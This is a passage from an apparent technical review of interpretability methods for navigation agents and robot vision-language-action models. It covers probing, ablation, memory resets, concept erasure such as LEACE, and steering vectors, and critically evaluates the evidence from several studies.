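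Janny and colleagues also looked for longer plans in their agent's value estimate, the output that predicts future reward. In one episode with the real robot, people blocked the doorway on its chosen route. The estimate fell when the robot turned away to look for another route, and became negative when it couldn't get past some glass panels. When the robot gave up and headed back, the estimate jumped before any new route had succeeded, and it finished at 2.5, the reward for reaching the goal. The researchers interpret the jump as a sign of replanning, but this is a single episode, and the estimate could have risen simply because the robot was now facing open space in the right direction. Elsewhere in the study, the robot committed to long routes that a person would quickly have recognised as hopeless, and the researchers found no evidence of correct long-term plans.

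## Testing whether the agent uses what it encodes

A hidden state can hold a lot of information that never affects what the agent does. The choice of action depends only on the differences between the policy layer's action scores, so at any one step, an agent with six actions responds to at most five directions in a 512-dimensional hidden state. Information along the other 507 affects actions only if the recurrent unit later moves it into one of those five. A probe can use all 512, so its score doesn't show whether the information it finds affects the agent's actions.

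Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed how wide the gap can be between what a model encodes and what it uses. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, by removing one grammatical property at a time from its internal vectors and measuring how often it still predicted the right word. A linear probe could find the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing that information slightly raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much removal hurt word prediction was only about 0.09, though six is a small sample for a correlation.

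### Finding the units a probe relies on

The weakest test doesn't touch the agent at all. It asks which hidden units the probe depends on, in the hope that the agent depends on them too. Dwivedi and colleagues did this with SHAP, which gives each unit a Shapley value. Let $f_x(S)$ be the output to expect from the boosted trees at a given time step when only the units in the set $S$ have known values. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is

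$$\phi_i = \sum_{R} \frac{1}{M!}\Big[f_x(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - f_x(P_i^R)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the number of units, $R$ runs over every order in which they could be revealed, and $P_i^R$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in $R$. The value is the average change in the prediction when unit $i$ is revealed.

A hypothetical probe for target visibility has three units, A, B and C. Its expected output is 0.2 when no unit's value is known, 0.5 when only A is known, 0.3 when only B is known, and 0.2 when only C is known. It is 0.8 with A and B, 0.6 with A and C, 0.3 with B and C, and 0.9 with all three.

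| Order | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The three averages add up to 0.7, the exact difference between the full prediction and the starting point. 512 units have too many possible orders to list, so the exact calculation uses a shortcut that works for decision trees. Dwivedi and colleagues ranked the units for a concept by averaging the absolute values over all validation steps. For most concepts, the averages fell sharply after the first few units.

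The ranking explains only the probe, so it can be misleading about the agent. For example, the PointNav agent's top unit for distance from the start is nearly constant, with a standard deviation of 0.00007. A decision tree can split on such small differences, but the policy layer has to multiply the unit's value by a weight. Even with a very large weight of 10, the unit would typically shift an action's score by 0.0007 and its odds against another action by less than 0.1%. The recurrent unit could amplify the signal first, but the ranking gives no evidence that it does.

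Shapley values can describe an agent if they divide up the agent's own performance. Janny and colleagues treated the robot's inputs as the players and its success rate and SPL as the payoff. They found that the robot relied heavily on its wheel odometry and range scan, and much less on its camera. The same calculation would work for groups of hidden units. It would be slow, since every combination of groups needs its own set of navigation episodes, but four groups have only 16 combinations.

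### Holding units at their average

Dwivedi and colleagues used the SHAP rankings to choose which units to ablate. They replaced each chosen unit's activity with its mean over the training episodes, let the agent navigate, and compared the result with that of ablating randomly chosen units.

In ObjectNav, removing 10 target-visibility units lowered SPL far more than removing 50 random ones. Removing random units had no significant effect on any measure. The success rate began to fall only after more target-visibility units were removed. That order makes sense if the agent became slower to recognise its target, because its routes would get longer before it started to run out of steps. These results are the study's best evidence that the agent uses something on the concept list, although the units may represent nearness as much as visibility.

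The reachability units are harder to interpret. Removing them raised the success rate but moderately lowered SPL. An agent that has lost information about free floor should attempt more moves that fail, but Dwivedi and colleagues measured success, SPL and episode length, not failed moves. Their result shows that these units affect the route, but not that they do so by encoding where the floor is free.

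In PointNav, they tested the agent with the small visual encoder. Removing 50 reachability units made almost no difference, and neither did removing 50 random ones. But removing the 50 units most relevant to distance from the start brought success and SPL almost to zero, and episodes ran to the 500-step limit. Taken alone, this would suggest that the agent depends on its distance from the start. The researchers looked further and found that 6 of the 50 were also among the top 50 for distance to the target. Removing only those 6 caused a drastic drop. (The paper's introduction speaks of 5 units out of 512 for the target, while its account of the experiment gives 6.)

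An overlap of 6 is close to chance, since two unrelated lists of 50 units out of 512 would share $50 \times 50 / 512 \approx 4.9$ on average. Each random set of 50 should likewise have contained about five of the top target units, yet removing those sets did no harm. The damage must therefore come from a very small number of exceptional units. One candidate is unit 406, which ranked first for target distance and eleventh for distance from the start. A random set of 50 would include it only about one time in ten.

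The obvious next test is to remove the other 44 start-distance units and keep the shared 6. If the agent still navigated normally, distance from the start would have no visible role in its behaviour. Dwivedi and colleagues don't report that test, but they attribute the collapse to the loss of target distance, which seems right.

### How a removal can mislead

Sharing is one of three problems with ablation. A researcher can at least detect it by running the probes for all other concepts on the altered hidden states and checking which perform worse.

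Another problem is that the altered state may be one the agent never encounters. Suppose a unit is +1 when the target is visible and −1 when it isn't, and the target is visible on 10% of steps. The unit's mean is −0.8, so holding it there constantly signals that the target is absent. Such a signal would explain Dwivedi and colleagues' ObjectNav result as well as a loss of information would. If the target were visible half the time, the mean would be 0, a value the unit never takes, and the rest of the network might respond to it unpredictably.

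Random units are only a partial control for this. Many of them may hardly vary, so fixing their values would have little effect. A fairer control would use units that vary as much as the chosen ones and have similar weights in the policy layer. Researchers could also replace a unit's values with those recorded in a different episode, which keeps the unit within its normal range but removes its connection to the current scene.

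Redundancy causes the opposite error, where removing units seems harmless even though the agent uses the concept. If three units carry the same signal, the trees may rely on only one of them, and ablating that one leaves the agent two copies. Dwivedi and colleagues infer redundancy from the fact that their agents tolerated losing 10% of their units. The harmless removal of reachability units in PointNav is thus weak evidence that the agent ignores free space. A simple check is to train a new probe on the hidden state after the ablation. If the probe can still decode free space, the ablation hasn't removed the concept.

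### Moving and wiping the whole memory

Changing the entire hidden state leaves no redundant copy of a concept behind, but it can't isolate that concept. The memory transplant between blind agents is a test of this kind. In a building new to both agents, the second agent started with the first agent's final memory and repeated the first agent's journey.

The first agent's SPL was 62.9% and the second's was 85.0%, about as high as the best agents with cameras. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* also reports that transplanting the memory raised SPL by 13 points and success by 4 points compared with a memory of zeros. The 13 points are a fairer estimate of the memory's effect than the full 22-point difference between the agents, because a second agent with an empty memory has no more information than the first one had. The other 9 points must have another cause, perhaps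 the second agent's separate training.

The second agent did equally well on the return journey. A stored list of turns would help little in that direction, so the memory must hold something more like a layout.

This is strong evidence about what the memory contains, but weaker evidence about how the first agent uses it. The researchers trained the second agent to use the memories it received, much as one trains a probe, except that it outputs a route. The first agent never has to make the same trip twice, so it might preserve details that help the second agent but contribute little to its own navigation.

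A less famous experiment in the same study acts on the original agent. At every step, the researchers rebuilt its memory from only the last $k$ observations:

$$h_{t-k} = 0, \qquad h_i = \mathrm{LSTM}(o_i, h_{i-1}) \quad \text{for } i = t-k+1, \dots, t$$

(The LSTM's second vector, the cell state, also restarts at zero.) The agent's performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000 steps, in which it covers 89 m on average. An agent trained with unlimited memory might do worse with a shortened one simply because it wasn't trained that way, so the researchers also trained agents with a fixed memory length. The longest memory they could train with was 256 steps, and those agents still didn't match the original. So the blind agent uses information from hundreds of steps ago, though these results don't identify what that information is.

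Janny and colleagues tried something similar on their physical robot by setting its hidden state to zero at regular intervals. The robot receives its goal and its own position relative to where it started, and it probably uses its memory to smooth out noise in the position estimates. At each reset, the researchers therefore also had to make the robot's current pose the new starting point and recalculate the goal. This also answers much of the objection about unfamiliar states, because every episode begins with a hidden state of zero at a new starting point, although after a reset the robot may already be moving.

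They also reset the memory once, when the robot came within about 2 m of its goal. This reset was part of the robot's normal operation, and the robot did badly without it.

| Periodic reset | Reset near the goal | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 40% | 32.3% |
| None | Yes | 100% | 63.3% |
| Every 30 seconds | Yes | 85% | 58.9% |
| Every 10 seconds | Yes | 80% | 59.9% |
| Every 3 seconds | Yes | 75% | 55.9% |

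Janny and colleagues explain that the reset near the goal helps with the last metre and keeps the robot from stopping too early. The first two rows therefore show that the agent's memory affects its behaviour, in this case for the worse. They also make the other rows harder to interpret, because each periodic reset gives the robot a fresh frame of reference as well as an empty memory. If the fresh frame helps, the harm from forgetting alone could be greater than the drop from 100% to 75%.

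The samples are small. The percentages fit 20 episodes per setting, although the study labels them as coming from its set of 14. With 20 episodes, a fall from 20 successes to 17 could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.23$ by Fisher's exact test), and a fall to 15 is borderline ($p \approx 0.05$). The robot's success rate in the main evaluation averaged 92.5% over four rounds of 20 episodes, so 17 successes (85%) look even less unusual.

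The researchers report that the robot got stuck because it could no longer remember which areas it had explored. The SPL figures are consistent with this. Successful episodes had an average efficiency of 0.63 with normal memory and 0.75 with a reset every three seconds. Forgetting is unlikely to have improved the robot's routes, so the robot probably failed on episodes that required detours and succeeded on the direct ones. It made three decisions per second, so its memory covered about nine steps, yet it still reached its goal three times out of four. The blind agents would be helpless with so little memory, which fits the earlier finding that agents with vision keep less of a map.

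### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure aims to remove one concept from the hidden state and disturb everything else as little as possible. It acts on directions, which are weighted combinations of units, so it applies whether the concept is spread over 3 units or 300.

Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier for the property, removed the directions it relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until no classifier did better than always giving the most common answer. Repeating the process removes redundant copies of the information that earlier rounds missed.

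It can also remove a great deal. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and these were the results for four of the six properties:

| Property | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
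| Beginning of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The last column is essential because it shows that removing 738 random directions does nearly as much damage as erasing grammatical relations, which is severe. The result for parts of speech is much more convincing evidence that the model uses the information it encodes.

Elazar and colleagues added a second control to check whether erasure also removes properties correlated with the intended one. They gave the true value of the property back to the model as an extra input and retrained only the later layers. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for parts of speech, so the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage. It recovered only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the erasure had removed something else as well. Researchers could run a similar test on the six shared units in PointNav by supplying the true target distance directly to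 the policy layer, retraining only that layer, and checking whether the agent recovers.

Whether a model uses a property can also depend on the situation. The phrase result comes from tests in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, erasing information about where phrases begin and where they end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, somewhat more than the random control did. An agent could likewise ignore its visit history in a small room and depend on it in a large one, so a finding that erasure does no harm applies only to the kind of episode tested.

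Later work has made erasure more precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the iterative method with two newer ones. In two of three cases, removing random directions harmed the model more than the iterative method did, so the iterative results gave no evidence that the model used the erased information. This didn't happen with either newer method.

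Both rest on a simple fact, which *LEACE* (2023) proves. No linear predictor of a concept can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of the concept. To erase target visibility, it is therefore enough to make the average state with the target in view equal to the average state without it. Let $\delta$ be the difference between those two averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the hidden state. For a yes/no concept and an invertible $\Sigma$, the LEACE formula reduces to

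$$r(h) = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

The fraction estimates how far the state lies towards "yes", and the formula subtracts that multiple of $\delta$. Among all linear edits with a shift that erase the concept, this one changes the hidden state least on average. Mean projection, the other new method, leaves out $\Sigma$. It is quicker to compute and gave very similar results in the 2025 comparison.

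The guarantee covers only linear predictors. Suppose a unit is 0 when the target is out of view, −1 when it is in view on the left and +1 when it is in view on the right, with left and right equally common. The unit's average is 0 whether or not the target is in view, so LEACE has nothing to remove from it. But a decision tree could detect the target perfectly by checking whether the value is near 0, and so could the recurrent unit's non-linear gates. After erasure, the policy layer's scores have the same average whether or not the target is in view, but the next hidden state may still depend on whether it is.

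*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have the same average in two classes and still distinguish them when measured by AUC. For example, suppose a unit is 0 whenever the target is out of view. When the target is in view, the unit is +1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but a randomly chosen "in view" step has a higher value than an "out of view" step 75% of the time, so the AUC is 0.75. A researcher who checks an erasure with AUC, the usual score for navigation probes, might wrongly conclude that the erasure formula had failed.

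Recurrent agents are also difficult to test because if target visibility is erased at one step, the next camera image restores it. Researchers would have to repeat the erasure at every step, much as *LEACE* applies it to every layer of a language model in turn. A single erasure would be more informative for visit history, because the current image can't restore it. An agent that relied on that history should then return to places it had already searched.

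### Writing a concept into the memory

Removing a concept can show that an agent needs it. Writing in a false value tests a more specific prediction, that the agent should behave as if the false value were true. The two operations are mathematically similar. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that steering a model by deleting a concept's direction is a special case of LEACE, and extends the framework to switching one value for another. In the formula above, subtracting twice as much reverses the difference between the two averages, so states with the target in view look, on average, like states without it.

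The most detailed experiment of this kind is in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which studies an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. It can't pull a box, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has three recurrent layers, and each layer's cell state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

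The researchers probed for two concepts at each square. One was the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also take the value "never". The probes were linear, so each value $k$ had its own vector of weights $w_k$, and the researchers could write that value into square $(x, y)$ by adding the vector to the cell state there:

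$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then wrote "never" into squares along the short route at every step, and wrote a direction into the first square of the long one until the agent had entered it. They used two sets of 200 levels, one with routes for the agent and one with routes for a box, and made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, the researchers added random vectors of about the same length.

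| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, presumably because any disturbance along the short route can steer the agent away from it. Their success also varied widely between sets of vectors, with standard deviations of up to 38 points. The probe vectors had a modest advantage for the box's route in the first layer. Their advantage was large elsewhere, and damage alone can't easily explain it, since the agent still had to finish the puzzle.

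It is less clear that the vectors represent exactly the concepts they are labeled with. Writing "never" into a square might affect the agent as a wall would, which would also make it take the longer route. The direction vector is stronger evidence, but it applies to only one square, and the agent had to work out the rest of the long route itself. After the intervention, the probes showed changes to the plan in squares across the board, as one would expect if the agent had replanned using the new information. The researchers also used the method to encourage correct solutions in levels that the agent couldn't normally solve. They report that the agent responded as expected, and simply disrupting its computation would be unlikely to make it better at a puzzle.

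Evidence from training also suggests that the agent uses the two concepts. The researchers saved the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million and gave each version five extra steps to compute before it moved. The more accurately probes could decode the concepts from a version, the more additional levels it solved with the extra steps. This is only a correlation, and many things improve together during training, but it links the concepts to a behaviour that planning would explain.

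The Sokoban agent was convenient to test because it sees the entire board and its memory has a place for every square, so the researchers knew which part of the memory to edit. A GRU with 512 units has no such layout, but a researcher can still add or switch a direction in its hidden state. Target visibility in ObjectNav would be a good first choice because it gives specific predictions. If the hidden state is edited to encode "visible" when no target is in view, the agent should approach an empty spot or stop too early. If it is edited to encode "not visible" when the target is a bowl in plain view, the agent should walk past the bowl, and a general drop in SPL would not match either prediction.

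## Probing agents built on vision-language models

Unlike a recurrent agent, which has one memory vector to probe at each step, an agent built on a vision-language model has thousands of vectors, and no single one serves as its memory. At every step, the navigation models that Makowski and colleagues studied split the instruction and the sampled past images into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from that token's old vector and, through a mechanism called attention, from the vectors of other tokens. The hidden state is therefore a grid of vectors $h_{l,i}$, one for each layer $l$ and token $i$.

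Past images stay in the input, so the agent can recognise a place by comparing the current image with an old one, without having stored anything about it. A control probe for visit history, trained on the inputs, therefore needs all the sampled images, not only the latest.

Written instructions add concepts to the list. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, give the example "walk past the pool table, then stop in front of the television". To follow it, an agent needs to recognise two landmarks and keep track of whether it has passed the first. The candidate concepts are the landmarks, the current subtask and progress through the instruction. A simulator can supply the distance covered along a reference route, but it doesn't store which part of a sentence applies at a given step. Progress also rises with elapsed time, and one of the agents, CorrectNav, receives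 time tags with its past images, so a probe for progress has to outperform one that uses only elapsed time.

### Choosing a layer and a token position

The best evidence on where to probe comes from vision-language-action models, which have a similar design but control robot arms rather than navigate, so their results are only a guide. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five of them in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. In one experiment, they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and tried to restore the goal by editing the vectors of the instruction tokens. In π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, adding a single direction at layer 2 led the arm to complete the intended task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 for a random direction. Layer 5 also worked, but earlier attempts at layers 9 and 13 had failed, probably because the model has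 already passed the goal on to other tokens by those layers.

Information about movement may be easier to change in later layers. Häon, Stocking and colleagues activated neurons associated with "up" in OpenVLA, another robot-arm model (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). The average displacement along the measured axis was 0.007 when they activated neurons in early layers and 0.086 when they activated neurons in late layers.

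The right token to probe also depends on the concept. The model computes its first output from the vector at the last input position, so that is a natural place to look for the next action. The instruction's words are a better place to look for the goal, and the image patches are better for a landmark's location. Probing 20 positions in each of 30 layers takes 600 probes, and the best of them will look good partly by chance. Researchers should therefore use one set of rooms to choose the layer and position, and report the score from another.

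Averaging over positions would avoid having to choose one, but it can be harmful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) cites a finding by Grant and colleagues that averaging "destroys action-critical information". Grant and colleagues' own results show that this effect depends on the model.

Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector into a few learned features and then rebuild it. One version rebuilt each token's vector separately, and the other rebuilt only the average of the token vectors and copied it to every position. They then replaced the original vectors with the rebuilt ones and let the robot act in simulation.

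| Model | Success, unmodified | Rebuilt token by token | Rebuilt from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |

π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time, with a token for each, and averaging removes the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing. The usual measure of reconstruction quality gave no warning, since the error was at most 5% of the variance. The method of substitution mattered as well. The collapse in OpenVLA-OFT disappeared when the researchers applied the result as a correction to the original vectors, which preserves whatever the autoencoder missed.

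Even in the models where averaging did little harm in this test, it did more harm elsewhere. When the researchers restored a missing goal in X-VLA with a separate edit for each instruction token, the arm succeeded in 50 of 90 episodes. With the same edit averaged over the tokens, it succeeded in 14. A navigation study that probes only averaged vectors could therefore miss the current subtask even if the agent encodes it clearly at a few positions.

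### Concepts from the vocabulary

A language model already has words for landmarks and directions, and researchers can use them to find candidate concepts without any labels. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, whose output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{FFN}_l = \sum_j z_{l,j}\, v_{l,j}$$

The activity $z_{l,j}$ of neuron $j$ depends on the input, but its value vector $v_{l,j}$ is fixed. The value vector has the same length as the vectors that the model converts into words at its output, so multiplying it by the output table $W_{LM}$ gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. For a concept $c$ with a set of words $T(c)$, Makowski and colleagues select the neurons

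$$S_l(c) = \{\, j : \mathrm{TopK}(W_{LM} v_{l,j}) \cap T(c) \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

with $K = 20$, so a neuron counts as a "left" neuron if "left" is among its 20 highest-scoring words. They can then fix its activity at a chosen value $\beta$, which changes the layer's output by $(\beta - z_{l,j})\,v_{l,j}$. If the activity was 2 and $\beta$ is 10, the change is eight times the value vector.

The top words of some neurons are closely related. For example, Häon and colleagues found a neuron in PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which several robot models are based, whose top words include "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". They counted a neuron as interpretable if at least 4 of its top 30 words followed a common pattern. In a sample of 10 neurons per layer, about as many met this criterion after robot training as before it.

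Other matches are less convincing. Grant and colleagues sorted the 16,384 neurons in one layer of π0.5 by their association with words for motion, objects, gripper state, direction and spatial relations, and these five categories together account for 97% of the neurons. It is unlikely that nearly every neuron in a general-purpose model has a specific role in moving a robot arm, so many of the labels probably mean little.

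### Concepts from contrasting situations

Another approach starts from recordings. Researchers collect hidden states from situations where the concept applies ($D_+$) and where it doesn't ($D_-$), and subtract one average from the other:

$$d_l = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{h \in D_+} h_l \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{h \in D_-} h_l, \qquad \tilde h_l = h_l + \alpha\, d_l$$

The direction $d_l$ is the same difference between averages that LEACE uses to erase a concept. Here researchers add it to the hidden state, scaled by $\alpha$. They need to sort the recordings into two groups, but not to assign an exact value to each step.

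Any other difference between the groups also becomes part of the direction. For example, if one group contains steps just before the agent stops and the other contains steps on the way, the direction also reflects elapsed time and the size of the target in the image, because both are greater in the first group. The filler instructions of Grant and colleagues provide a careful contrast. The scene stays the same, and the filler has as many tokens as the real instruction, so every other token keeps its position.

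A single average direction can still miss a concept. In SmolVLA, adding such a direction failed in all 150 episodes. When the researchers instead replaced each instruction token's vector with its average under the real instruction, the arm succeeded in 44 of 50 episodes. The model encoded the goal in a different form at each token position.

### What influences four navigation models

Makowski and colleagues used both approaches and also ran tests that alter the inputs, but they didn't train probes. They compared four models on R2R, a benchmark in which agents follow written directions through simulated buildings. CorrectNav writes its actions as text. DualVLN passes the language model's output to a separate network that generates the movement. AwareVLN can write out its reasoning before it acts, and NaVILA was developed for legged robots. The first three have published success rates of about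 65%, and NaVILA about 54%.

The researchers tested whether the models respond to the parts of an image that a person would consider relevant. They blurred groups of image patches and measured each group's influence by how much the predicted path changed in position and heading. They then compared the most influential pixels with their hand annotations at the 200 decision points. They repeated the comparison with integrated gradients, which estimates influence from the model's gradients. In a separate test, they blurred the oldest images in memory and let the agents navigate.

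| Model | Top 1% of pixels inside annotation, blurring | Same, gradients | Success, memory intact | Half of memory blurred | 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 56.0% | 50.0% | 35.8% |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 58.2% | 49.3% | 15.7% |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 48.5% | 44.0% | 21.6% |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 50.0% | 48.5% | 14.2% |

The researchers conclude that the models are about as sensitive to irrelevant regions as to relevant ones, but the scores need to be compared with what a random map would get, which equals the annotated share of the image. They don't give this share, but it can be estimated from their other results. For the most influential half of the pixels, precision was between 0.34 and 0.40. The annotations must therefore cover at least 20% of the image, and no more than about 34% if they are no denser in the less influential half. The best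 score, 0.66, is roughly two to three times what a random map would get, so the models respond more to what people find relevant, though far from exclusively. Some of the other regions may also be useful to an agent in ways the annotators didn't consider, such as the edge of a wall it has to avoid.

Makowski and colleagues also claim that the agents encode their progress through the instruction. They tested this by altering the inputs while each model followed the correct route. Blurring old images changed the predictions of CorrectNav and DualVLN more as the models got further along the route. The researchers also replaced words in the instruction with their opposites, beginning with the earliest words. These two models' later decisions stayed stable until the replacements reached later parts of the text, so the part of the instruction that matters seems to move forward as the agent advances.

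Of the other two models, NaVILA was sensitive to the text mainly at the beginning of the route. AwareVLN was unstable near the end regardless of how many words had changed, and the researchers can't explain why. They found no common pattern across the four models.

Even CorrectNav and DualVLN could produce these results without an internal record of progress. An agent that sees stairs might respond to the word "stairs" only because it matches the current image. To separate the two explanations, researchers could use routes that pass through the same hallway twice and probe for the current subtask there. The images would be similar on both visits, but the correct subtask would differ.

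Yao and colleagues offer a way to estimate the stage without hand labels. For each image $t$, they combine attention with gradients to calculate how much each of the $L$ instruction tokens contributes to the chosen action. If $p_t(i)$ is token $i$'s share of the total, the estimated stage is

$$\mu_t = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{i-1}{L-1}\, p_t(i)$$

The score runs from 0 for the first token to 1 for the last. For a five-token instruction whose last two tokens share the influence equally, the score is 0.875. The researchers use it to favour past images from the same stage when they explain a decision. They report that heat maps from existing methods hardly change from one stage to the next.

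On NaVILA, 43.7% of the area their method highlighted was relevant to the instruction, compared with 35.9% for the older method Grad-CAM and 9.1% for DEX-AR, which is designed for vision-language models. But this score measures relevance to the whole instruction, so highlighting a landmark the agent has already passed can still raise a method's score. The estimated stage also comes from the policy itself, so a probe trained to predict it would test whether two readings of the same model agree, not whether the agent knows where it is in the instruction.

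### Steering the navigation models

Makowski and colleagues next tested whether concepts from the vocabulary affect movement. They compared DualVLN with Qwen2.5-VL, the model it was built from, and found that neurons matching "forward", "left", "right" and "stop" remained after the navigation training, even though DualVLN writes its moves as arrow symbols rather than words. The training also added neurons for the arrows, particularly in the last layers.

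The researchers then fixed the neurons for one concept at 10 and those for its opposite at −10. Boosting "forward" and suppressing "turn" increased forward moves by 3.2% and reduced left turns by 19.3%, but right turns fell by only 0.8%. Boosting "left" and suppressing "right" increased left turns by 7.8% and reduced right turns by 3.0%. All the changes are in the expected direction, but they come from five episodes, and the researchers don't report a comparison with random neurons. The large difference between left and right turns in the first test is also unexpected, since "turn" doesn't specify a direction.

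The experiment with AwareVLN is better controlled. The model wrote out its reasoning in 12% of decisions with its usual camera, but in only 3% with a lower fisheye camera like the one on the robot. The researchers calculated the average difference between states that led to reasoning and states that led directly to an action, then added it in one layer at the first output token. They tested this intervention on 306 decisions.

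| Strength $\alpha$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, mean-difference vector | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Reasoning, random vector | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The direction clearly controls whether the model reasons. To test whether the reasoning improves navigation, the researchers used a physical robot in 8 scenes with 12 instructions. The unmodified model ran first. If an operator judged that it had gone the wrong way and would not correct itself, or that it was stuck in a loop, the researchers turned on steering with $\alpha = 3$. Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, and the robot recovered from 59.3% of its failures.

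These percentages fit 43 trials, with 16 initial successes and 16 recoveries from 27 failures. The success rate couldn't fall, because the robot received help only after it had failed. The operator also told the system when something was wrong, which the agent had not worked out itself. Some failed runs might have recovered with a random vector or more time, but the study includes neither comparison on the robot. The result shows that a direction found in simulation can be useful on a real robot, but not how much of the improvement comes from reasoning.

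### Does a word mean the same inside the policy?

Experiments on robot arms give some support to the idea that a neuron whose top words include "slow" represents slowness. In simulation, activating "fast" neurons in OpenVLA produced movements 27.7% larger on average than activating "slow" ones. Häon and colleagues also trained a version of the π0 model on demonstrations that varied in speed or height, without mentioning either in the instructions. Activating "low" neurons then gave the lowest paths on a real arm, and activating "slow" neurons gave the smallest predicted movements. Random neurons made little difference. The model had apparently connected words from its earlier training with unlabelled variations in the demonstrations.

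But "high" and "fast" had hardly any effect, perhaps because the arm already moved high and fast by default. The speed result also applies only to predicted actions, since the robot carried out only the unsteered ones. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of "slow" neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that the same vector can behave differently in another model or task.

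Object names are more doubtful as labels for a model's activations. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations while a real arm handled an object, then replayed them during a different task. When they moved the original object 10 to 15 cm before the replay, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. The replayed activity seems to specify a place, though a researcher might well have named it after the object. Grant and colleagues replayed whole layers rather than neurons selected by the words associated with them, so the result doesn't show what those neurons represent. In simulation, however, changing the object's name in the instruction had no significant effect on where π0.5's arm ended up.

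The same models encode the instruction clearly enough for a linear probe to identify the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy. Yet when Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes. How much a model uses the instruction depends on the scene. Without any instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of episodes on tasks where the scene made the goal fairly obvious, but in only 12% on tasks where one scene allowed several goals.

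Wulff and Cangelosi used 10,000 recorded steps to test how particular kinds of words affect π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered the instruction, restored the original activations in one layer at a time, and measured how the error in the predicted action changed. In both models, an empty instruction had a strong effect, and reversed directions, such as "left" for "right", had an especially strong one. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had a much weaker effect. In GR00T N1.7, this had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the correct object. The researchers compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a large effect shows that a word influences the action, not that the model interprets it correctly.

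The evidence therefore supports movement words better than object words as names for internal concepts. Landmarks are objects, so naming a navigation agent's neurons after them requires a stricter test than checking whether the agent turns left more often. Researchers could activate the "stairs" neurons at junctions where the stairs are sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. If the neurons represent stairs, the agent should turn towards the stairs in both cases. If it always turns the same way, the neurons represent a movement that often occurred with stairs in training.

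## Measuring how much behaviour the concepts account for

Even if probes can decode target visibility, target distance and free space from an ObjectNav agent, and editing each one changes the agent's behaviour as predicted, the three concepts together could account for nine in ten of the agent's moves or only one in ten. To find out, researchers have to test them together.

### What "complete" could mean

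A list of concepts could be complete if the concepts' values are enough to predict the agent's actions. A much stricter standard requires the list to account for everything in the hidden state. A list could also be complete for a particular purpose, such as deciding whether to let a robot work near a staircase, if it covers everything that decision depends on.

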